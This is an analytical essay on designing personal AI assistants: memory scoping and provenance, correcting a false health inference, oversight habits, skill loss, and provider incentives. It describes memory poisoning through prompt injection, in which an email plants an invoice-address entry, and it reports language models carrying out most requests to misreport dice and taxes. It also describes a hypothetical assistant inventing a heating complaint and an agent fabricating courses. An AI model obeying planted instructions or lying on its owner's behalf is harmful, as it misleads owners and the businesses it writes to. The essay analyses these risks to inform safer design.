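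Keeping work and private life in separate memories limits where a fact can turn up. MemoSync assigns each entry to the user, one project or one session. Before it uses an entry from another project, it rewrites the entry for the current project and asks the user to approve it. In the experiment, entries applied as widely as people wanted 76% of the time with MemoSync and 58% with the shared file. MemoSync was not reliably better than automatic memory on this measure, perhaps because the two websites were so similar that a rule from one did little harm in the other. Dana's work and private life have less in common than those websites. If she asks the assistant for help with a job application one evening, it should not use that when it writes to her manager the next morning.

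Finer controls also mean more decisions. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Eight discussed having a control on every message, and four of those declined it. Participants wanted to control where information applies, who can see it, how long the assistant keeps it and where it came from, and one such setting can cover many messages.

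Twelve interviews can't establish how common these preferences are, but the people interviewed had strong reasons to care about both the benefits and the risks of an assistant's memory. An assistant that remembers its user is in a wheelchair can suggest only restaurants she can enter, without making her explain each time. It could also bring up her disability in a task where it isn't relevant.

### Leaving some things out by default

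Most memory research is about what an assistant should keep. Xu and colleagues instead asked 146 people to describe times when they had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten, and derived 15 categories from the 179 incidents. Some categories, such as health and religion, appear in privacy laws, but others, such as shame, poor self-image and conflicts with friends, usually don't. The categories are also narrower than "work" or "family". For example, a person may be happy for the AI to remember that she works in technology but not that she is looking for another job.

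The researchers built these categories into a prototype called Fence. It protects all 15 by default, and the user deselects any she wants the assistant to remember. When a message falls into a protected category, the assistant can still use it to answer, but it saves nothing from that conversation to memory. The chat itself disappears after 24 hours unless the user changes the setting.

The 15 people who had struggled to make the mock assistant forget something tried Fence on the same task. Twelve found its memory easier to understand and ten trusted it more, but there was no reliable drop in mental effort. These were first impressions from a single session with an invented scenario.

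Fence relies on a small model to recognise the categories. On 1,300 test messages, the model missed 18% of the category labels that the researchers had assigned, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. A larger commercial model missed only 6% but assigned about as many wrong labels. A wrong label has a large effect because Fence then excludes the whole conversation, and one participant pointed out that a long-running chat can contain months of unrelated work.

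The classifier can also be right about the category but wrong about what the owner wants. A fictional character's traumatic past is sensitive material, but a novelist needs the assistant to remember it. Dana may want most health information kept out of memory but an allergy saved, because she could become ill if the assistant forgot it when ordering lunch. For most other sensitive facts, exclusion is the safer default, because she can repeat a fact the assistant didn't save but can't always undo the consequences of it remembering one it should have forgotten.

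Dash and colleagues tried a different protection, which rewrites a message before the assistant receives it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" This works for general questions, but an assistant that is booking an appointment has to know who the appointment is for.

A filter on what the owner types would also miss most of what a personal assistant reads. If a clinic emails Dana about an appointment, the assistant can learn from her inbox about an illness she never mentioned. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same memory rules to information from connected accounts.

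### Information carries the norms of its setting

Even an accurate entry can do harm if it reaches the wrong person. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, explains this with her theory of *contextual integrity*. Each setting in which people share information has norms about where that information may go. The norms depend on the kind of information, whom it concerns, who sends and receives it, and under what conditions. Passing it on in a way that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. For example, a patient expects her doctor to send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to her employer.

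Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents said they would rather have an AI than a person read them a sensitive document, provided that the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if the images went to a technology company.

Memory can change how an assistant uses a fact after the owner has shared it. If Dana mentions a medicine while asking about side effects, she expects the assistant to use that fact to answer her. Once the assistant stores the fact, it can use it in every later task, including when it writes to outsiders. An assistant used by Taheri, who is disabled, inserted a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

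The YouTuber Matt Robb complained that Muse exposed his address during a Marketplace sale. His case shows why a simple rule isn't enough. Sellers often give buyers an address, so a ban on sharing it would make collection impossible. But they normally share it once the buyer has agreed to come at a specific time when someone will be home. Robb says his buyer came while he was away. If so, Muse shared accurate information for a sale he wanted, but without meeting the condition that would have made sharing it appropriate. This would be true whether the address came from memory, his profile or an old message.

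For the assistant to check such conditions, a memory entry has to include more than the fact:

> Home address
> From: your message on the 2nd, about a grocery delivery
> Share with: delivery companies you have ordered from
> Anyone else: ask

If Dana later sells a bicycle, the assistant can check the buyer against this entry and ask, "Send your home address to Sam? You haven't agreed on a collection time yet." Because the question includes the missing condition, Dana can agree on a time before Sam gets her address.

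Guo and colleagues further distinguish between permission to keep a fact, to use it and to mention it. Dana may want her assistant to remember that two friends have divorced and to seat them apart at a dinner, without mentioning the divorce in the invitation. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that make a model check whether a remembered fact is still valid, permitted and useful, then ignore it, use it silently, mention it or ask. In 400 comparisons, two judging models preferred the replies written with these instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. This is only early evidence, because no people judged the replies and the improvement was not reliable for two of the five models tested.

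The assistant can use a remembered fact without mentioning it in a message to an outsider and still list it in the owner's activity record.

### False and planted entries

A false entry often begins with an ordinary misunderstanding. The assistant may mistake a friend's illness for the owner's, a joke for a fact, or its own decision for the owner's preference, as when it declined a dinner on Dana's behalf and then noted that she avoids evening events.

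Someone else can also plant an entry through prompt injection, for example by making the assistant remember that invoices should go to a new address. Xu and colleagues note that such attacks on memory have succeeded in research and against products in use. A planted entry can outlast the email that carried it, so when the assistant acts on it weeks later, Dana may see nothing that connects the action to the attack.

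*Provenance*, the record of where an entry came from and when, helps with both problems. The program should record whether the text came from the owner, a document or the model's own inference. It can then refuse to save anything from outside material without the owner's approval. If Dana sees "Send invoices to this address" with the source "hotel offer, received on the 6th", she can tell at once that something is wrong. But text she copies from an email into the chat would appear to come from her, so a memory entry should never give the assistant a new permission, whatever its source.

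### A wrong entry about Dana's health

On the evening of the 15th, after flying home from Denver, Dana types, "My back is killing me after that flight. Move tomorrow's site visit to Monday." The assistant moves the visit and also saves "Dana has chronic back pain", although she only mentioned pain on one evening.

Overnight, a background process combines this entry with an earlier search for an office chair that Dana made for a new colleague. Her profile now contains the sentence "Dana manages a chronic back condition and avoids site visits." Neither the entry nor the search supports this claim, though it appears to rest on both.

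Three weeks later, Maria Ortiz invites Dana to walk through a new venue. The assistant finds the sentence in Dana's profile and drafts a reply suggesting a video call. The draft doesn't mention Dana's back. Dana has to approve emails to people outside the company, but she assumes the call is meant to save time and sends the reply.

The following week the assistant books a hotel and writes "guest has a back condition" in the special requests box. The approval prompt shows the price and cancellation terms but not this box. Dana learns of the entry when the receptionist asks whether a firm mattress will be all right.

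Several displays could have shown her the mistake earlier:

| Display | When Dana could have noticed | Why she might still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: "Saved: Dana has chronic back pain. Undo" | On the evening of the flight | She has already put her phone away |
| Memory page with the source and date of each entry | From that evening on | She may not open it for months |
| Profile summary | From the next morning | She may skim it, and it doesn't show where the claim came from |
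| Note beside the draft to Maria: "Suggested because of a back condition (inferred)" | Before the entry affected anyone else | She may read only the draft |
| Hotel prompt that lists the personal details it will send | Before the hotel received them | She may look only at the price |

The note beside the draft is probably the most useful of these, because Dana is already looking at the email and can judge the suggestion the note explains. The assistant could also have avoided the error by excluding health information from memory, if its classifier had recognised the remark as health information. A two-week expiry date would have removed the entry before Maria's invitation, but an assistant that labelled the pain "chronic" might not have set one.

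To correct the error, Dana has to do more than delete the sentence. The original message and the chair search still exist, so the overnight process could produce the same sentence again. The program should stop it from drawing that conclusion from them. It should not save "Dana does not have back pain" instead, because that would be another statement about her health, and it would be false the next time her back hurts. After she deletes the sentence, she could see this:

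> Removed from your profile: "Dana manages a chronic back condition and avoids site visits."
> Based on: your message after the Denver flight, and a search for office chairs. The assistant will no longer use these to infer anything about your health.
> Also deleted: the entry "Dana has chronic back pain".
> Affected: your reply to Maria Ortiz, and your hotel booking.
> Write to Maria / Ask the hotel to delete the note

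The program can list the affected actions only if it recorded which entries the model received for each one, and the list may include actions that the entry didn't change. Dana can check the correction by asking the assistant to answer another site invitation in a new chat. If it suggests a video call again, the old sentence may still be stored somewhere, and the record should show her which source the assistant used.

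## How interface choices affect trust and amplification

Dana can correct the sentence about her back once she sees it. Other effects of an assistant build up over weeks and don't appear in any single action. She may stop checking some of the work, give up on the assistant after a bad afternoon, or become unable to plan a workshop without it. She may also become able to do things she couldn't before, as proposals for personal models promise.

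### A model of one owner

Today's assistants mostly combine a general model with notes about the owner. Gwern Branwen's essay *Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes training a separate model for each owner instead. Branwen, a writer on AI who founded a company to build such systems, complains that chatbots store simple facts, such as the user's city, but don't learn permanently from corrections, so an hour spent correcting one is mostly wasted.

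His system would train on the owner's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it could predict what she would write or choose, and it would keep training on each new exchange. It could estimate its uncertainty by running several slightly different copies of the model, and ask the owner about cases where they disagree. Dana might get many questions in the first month, such as whether she would rather miss a client dinner or take a 6 a.m. flight. The questions should become rarer as the system trains on her answers.

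Branwen considers every interruption a burden and wants them to fall to a few hard questions a day. He wants some to remain because an assistant that never asks has probably misjudged how well it knows its owner.

He aims for a hundredfold increase in productivity. He writes less than one good piece a month, so this would mean up to three a day, with about 160 minutes to read, criticise and check each one. The model would write nearly all of the text. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a prototype trained on his own writing. The essay describes a research plan and reports no results, so it doesn't show that such a model amplifies anyone.

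In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (2025), AI researcher Colin Raffel starts from a worry about jobs. He imagines a "Colin model" that runs on his own computer and reproduces his voice, tastes and preferences. People who wanted its help would have to work with him, so the model would make him more valuable. He thinks models small enough for a laptop may soon be good enough for most work. Running one still means choosing among many models, versions and settings, so an interface for ordinary owners would have to make those choices for them.

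Branwen's owner would spend her time answering questions, so she needs a short queue of decisions that shows what depends on each answer, for example "This will affect how I handle invitations from suppliers." Raffel's owner mainly needs to control access. Her interface should show which devices hold the model, who can run it and what they have used it for.

Both proposals make mistakes harder to remove. Dana could delete "manages a chronic back condition" from her profile, but if the model had learned that belief in training, there would be no sentence to delete. Branwen proposes an append-only log, which the system adds to but never deletes from, so that developers can retrain the model from it at any time. A retrained model would learn the false belief again unless Dana could exclude the entry from training.

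The log should also record whether Dana wrote, edited or only approved each piece of text. Otherwise, if she sent 30 drafts without reading them properly, the model would train on its own writing as if it were hers.

### Whether a good imitation makes its owner dispensable

Suppose Dana approves 99 of every 100 drafts unchanged. Her employer might conclude that it needs the model more than it needs Dana.

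Branwen makes the same argument against ordinary chatbots. A programmer who reviews the work of ten agents slows them down, so a company has a reason to remove the programmer as soon as the agents can manage alone. For personal models, Branwen answers that the owner still decides what is worth doing. But the model is supposed to learn her values as well as her style, and Branwen thinks frequent questions could take it past 99% autonomy, so she has less to decide as the model improves.

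Raffel's argument assumes that Dana controls the Dana model, so a company that wanted it would have to hire her. But her employer holds years of her work email and might train a model on it without her. Raffel says a responsible version would need protection against theft. He also doubts that companies would keep a worker just because she had a local model if an AI worker could do the job cheaply.

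An interface can record when Dana overruled her model and how the decision turned out, though it can't settle who owns the model. The record could show whether her judgement adds something. For example, if she changed the venue twice and the client was happier both times, she has evidence that it does.

### Measures that can move in opposite directions

People who say that an assistant amplifies its owner may be measuring quite different things.

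| Measure | How Dana could check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Hours spent on travel and mail, including reviewing and correcting the assistant | Whether the work was good |
| Quality of the joint result | Whether the workshop went well | What she could have done alone |
| Errors caught | Share of the assistant's known mistakes that she stopped in time | Whether she could have avoided them by doing the task herself |
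| Skill kept | How well she plans a workshop without help | Whether she will ever need to |
| Decisions she can defend | Whether she can tell the client why she chose the venue | How long the decision took |

People can produce better work with an AI assistant without learning more. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

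Work done with AI can also give a false picture of what someone can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. In the final round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute correctly, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. They chose whether to ask, so the gap may partly reflect weaker players asking more often. But their performance with AI was systematically too high an estimate of how well they did afterwards without it.

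Speed is the easiest benefit to notice. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. Although the question was about new abilities, the largest category of answers, at 45%, was familiar work done faster. Work that had been beyond their reach made up 36.9%, and new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents, made up 12.4%. Doing work that was once beyond an owner's reach is closer to amplification than doing familiar work faster, which gives her time. The developers reported these changes themselves, and nobody checked the quality of the new work.

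None of the three studies measured whether people could defend their decisions. An owner could test this by picking a decision from last month's activity record and trying to explain it before opening the details.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

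Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may come simply from turning approval off. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she has little reason to interrupt. Once she turns approval off, she can stop a bad action only by interrupting, so the interruption rate could rise even if she paid less attention. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay. And the data don't measure how many mistakes nobody interrupted.

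Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model classified these reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

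Dana should be careful about copying this way of working. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's business customers and developers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. A personal assistant may send email all day, and interrupting it is often too late to stop a message. As she gains experience, she could let the assistant run searches without her approval and still approve messages to clients.

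Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made around 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. When the user seemed to be a novice in the subject, 15% of sessions succeeded with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% when the user had at least intermediate knowledge. Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than being a programmer.

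This suggests that an agent amplifies what its user already knows. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of tasks, but a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a successful session can make its user look more expert. If the link between expertise and success is real, an assistant that weakens Dana's knowledge of her field also weakens her ability to direct the assistant.

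### Human-like presentation and excessive reliance

Users may trust an assistant that writes like a capable colleague before it has earned that trust. Shome and colleagues' usability study of 31 newcomers to Manus and Operator offers some support. One participant came to treat the agent "as if it were an administrative assistant", and participants were charitable even when tasks failed. Average scores for each agent and task ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Yet one participant noticed that Manus had made up courses, so satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the work was sound.

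The main weakness of this evidence is that the study did not vary how human the agents seemed. People may have been generous because the agents were new to them, or because they found the work useful. Many were also wary. One didn't want to give an agent Google account details, and another would plan a trip by hand before comparing. The experiment on confident wording described earlier gives better evidence for a narrower claim, that the tone of an explanation can make people less likely to report an error in it.

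A personal model could make the problem worse. Its drafts will seem right to Dana partly because they sound like her. The model can copy Dana's tone perfectly and still get the cancellation date wrong, although Branwen sees the resemblance as a reason for trust. The assistant could write the email in her voice and list its dates, prices and promises separately in plain wording, with the source of each.

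### Unexplained errors and giving up

Fourteen of the 31 participants in the usability study ran into at least one operational error. Operator often froze on presentation websites, possibly because those sites block automated visitors, and it usually gave no error message. Some participants didn't realise anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their own security settings or themselves.

One participant thought Operator was handing back the whole task, "throwing the job back at me", when it asked them to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. Several people thought starting again would be quicker than having an agent correct its work. Shome and colleagues also found that people were unsure what the agents could do, and that users were expected to trust the agents before they had reason to. For instance, one participant complained that the agent planning a holiday never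 asked about preferences such as one bed or two.

An owner who doesn't know why a task failed can't tell which other tasks will fail. Dana might stop using the assistant for team meetings, which it handles well, because it once got stuck on a hotel website. Data from Claude Code are consistent with this. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's.

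But this figure describes single sessions and doesn't show whether people came back the next day. Anthropic's definition of trouble also includes repeated failures, and the novices' lack of knowledge may have caused both the trouble and the decision to stop. In the usability study, people often praised the agents after a failure. The evidence that one unexplained error drives owners away is therefore weaker than the evidence that it leaves them confused about what went wrong.

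Explaining a failure takes little space:

> The slide website blocked me, so I haven't made any slides there.
> I can make them as a file instead, or you can sign in and then hand control back to me.

Shome and colleagues recommend that agents distinguish finished, blocked and uncertain work, and hand over control when stuck. This would help even an owner who would never give up.

### Finished work and lost skill

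Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI help affects people doing work they are still learning. Their 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. Participants were randomly assigned to complete two coding tasks in Trio with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

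Anthropic reports that people with AI learned less on average in its study, scoring 50% on the quiz compared with 67% for the group without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference small enough to be chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, three of which involved active thinking and preserved learning. People who handed over the coding completely gained some speed.

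The researchers assigned access to AI at random, but participants chose how to use it. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, the experiment therefore shows that AI access lowered the average score, but not that different ways of using AI caused the differences in scores between users. More curious or more able engineers may have asked more conceptual questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also summarises trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate performance but harmed later performance without it. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

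AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that one study session raised students' test scores and that access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of the early gain may not have been learning. In what appears to be the same trial, the review reports that, among 211 participants, those who had AI explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they worked without it. Because participants chose how to use AI, differences between them may also explain this result.

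These experiments tested programming and study tasks, and the coding task took about an hour. The Decoder notes that agents, which need less involvement than the chat assistant in that study, could have a worse effect on skill. The results don't show how a year of using an assistant would affect a project manager.

Losing a skill may also be a fair trade. Maes did not want to repair her own car, and Dana may be glad never to search for flights again. But she needs some skills to supervise the assistant. If she no longer knows what makes a venue suitable for a workshop, she can't recognise a bad one. The engineers with AI were also furthest behind the others at finding faults.

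A finished booking for one venue gives her nothing to practise on. The assistant could show her this first:

> Larimer Hall: $1,200, seats 40, no cancellation after today.
> The library: $700, seats 30, you can cancel until the day before.
> You expect 14 people. What matters most for this workshop?

The user would make the choice and see the reasons for it, while the assistant did the searching. She could switch this arrangement off for flights. An "explain" button would also help if she wanted to learn, since asking for explanations was associated with better results in both trials.

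### Vague goals and dishonesty on the owner's behalf

Interface choices can also change what owners ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point. The real rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. In the second, 801 people did a similar task, but those offered a program could choose whether to use it.

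| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number ("if 3, report 3") | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in both studies. Köbis and colleagues attribute them to the moral discomfort of plainly asking for a lie, as in the instruction "if 3, report 6". Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and still feel fairly honest.

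The researchers' measure of honesty exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared how large the reported numbers were. The stakes were tiny, and people may behave differently when they could lose a client.

Owners usually instruct an assistant in ordinary language, and such instructions produced less cheating than the dial. In a further experiment with 390 people, about 25% of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, as judged by the people who wrote them. This was roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Requests to cheat were not reliably more common when people instructed machines than when they instructed other people. In a version where participants declared income for tax, they asked for slightly more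 cheating from machines than from people.

The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice task. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. A specific ban at the end of the user's instructions, such as one on misreporting the dice, usually reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty.

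Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports, as its title indicates, more cooperation in a game where a group can suffer a shared loss. The effect probably depends on the task and on what people have to specify.

Vague goals are riskier when the assistant speaks for someone. Suppose Dana types, "Get me the best refund you can from the Denver hotel." The assistant might falsely claim that the heating was broken, and the hotel would receive that complaint under Dana's name even though she never asked the assistant to lie. A setting such as "negotiate harder" carries the same risk, because she can't tell from it what the assistant will say.

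Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret an instruction. Dana's assistant could show her the claim before it sends the message:

> This email says the heating didn't work. I have no record of that.
> Remove the claim / It's true, keep it / I'll write to the hotel myself

An assistant should make it easy not to delegate. In both of the language experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

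### Whose interests the assistant serves

The company that provides an assistant may gain from design choices that don't help the person it represents. Observer describes Meta's Muse as an attempt to own a "control point", which gives a company unusual influence over what others can choose. If people ask one assistant to find hotels, products and news, it influences which businesses they see. Branwen goes further and argues that chatbots serve the companies that own them, which profit from advertising and subscriptions.

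Meta says it does not share Muse data with its advertising systems and that users can stop the company from training models on their interactions. These promises cover information that leaves Muse but don't cover whether a business relationship could affect which hotel Muse recommends. Observer's article is commentary and reports no evidence of such an effect.

Other ways of paying have problems too. Branwen proposes a subscription that could cost more than $1,000 a month at first, so that the company has no reason to sell attention. But a subscription business still gains when leaving is difficult, and a model trained on five years of Dana's mail would be very hard to give up. To switch, she would need to take the log and train a new model elsewhere. Raffel prefers models that owners run themselves, partly because providers withdraw versions that people depend on. This relies on other companies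 continuing to release expensive models for free, and he worries that they may stop.

None of these sources tests whether owners notice a provider's influence. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with manipulative websites, in which people supervising an agent usually noticed nothing wrong. Those manipulations were visible on the screen, but if an assistant ranks a partner's hotel first and shows Dana only that one, she can't see that the ranking was influenced.

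Each choice may also look reasonable by itself. Dana wouldn't question a hotel at $190 a night, even if a similar one nearby cost $175. She might if her activity record showed that seven of her last nine hotels pay the provider a commission, but the provider has little reason to disclose that. She could get some protection by occasionally giving the same request to another company's assistant and comparing the hotels they find.
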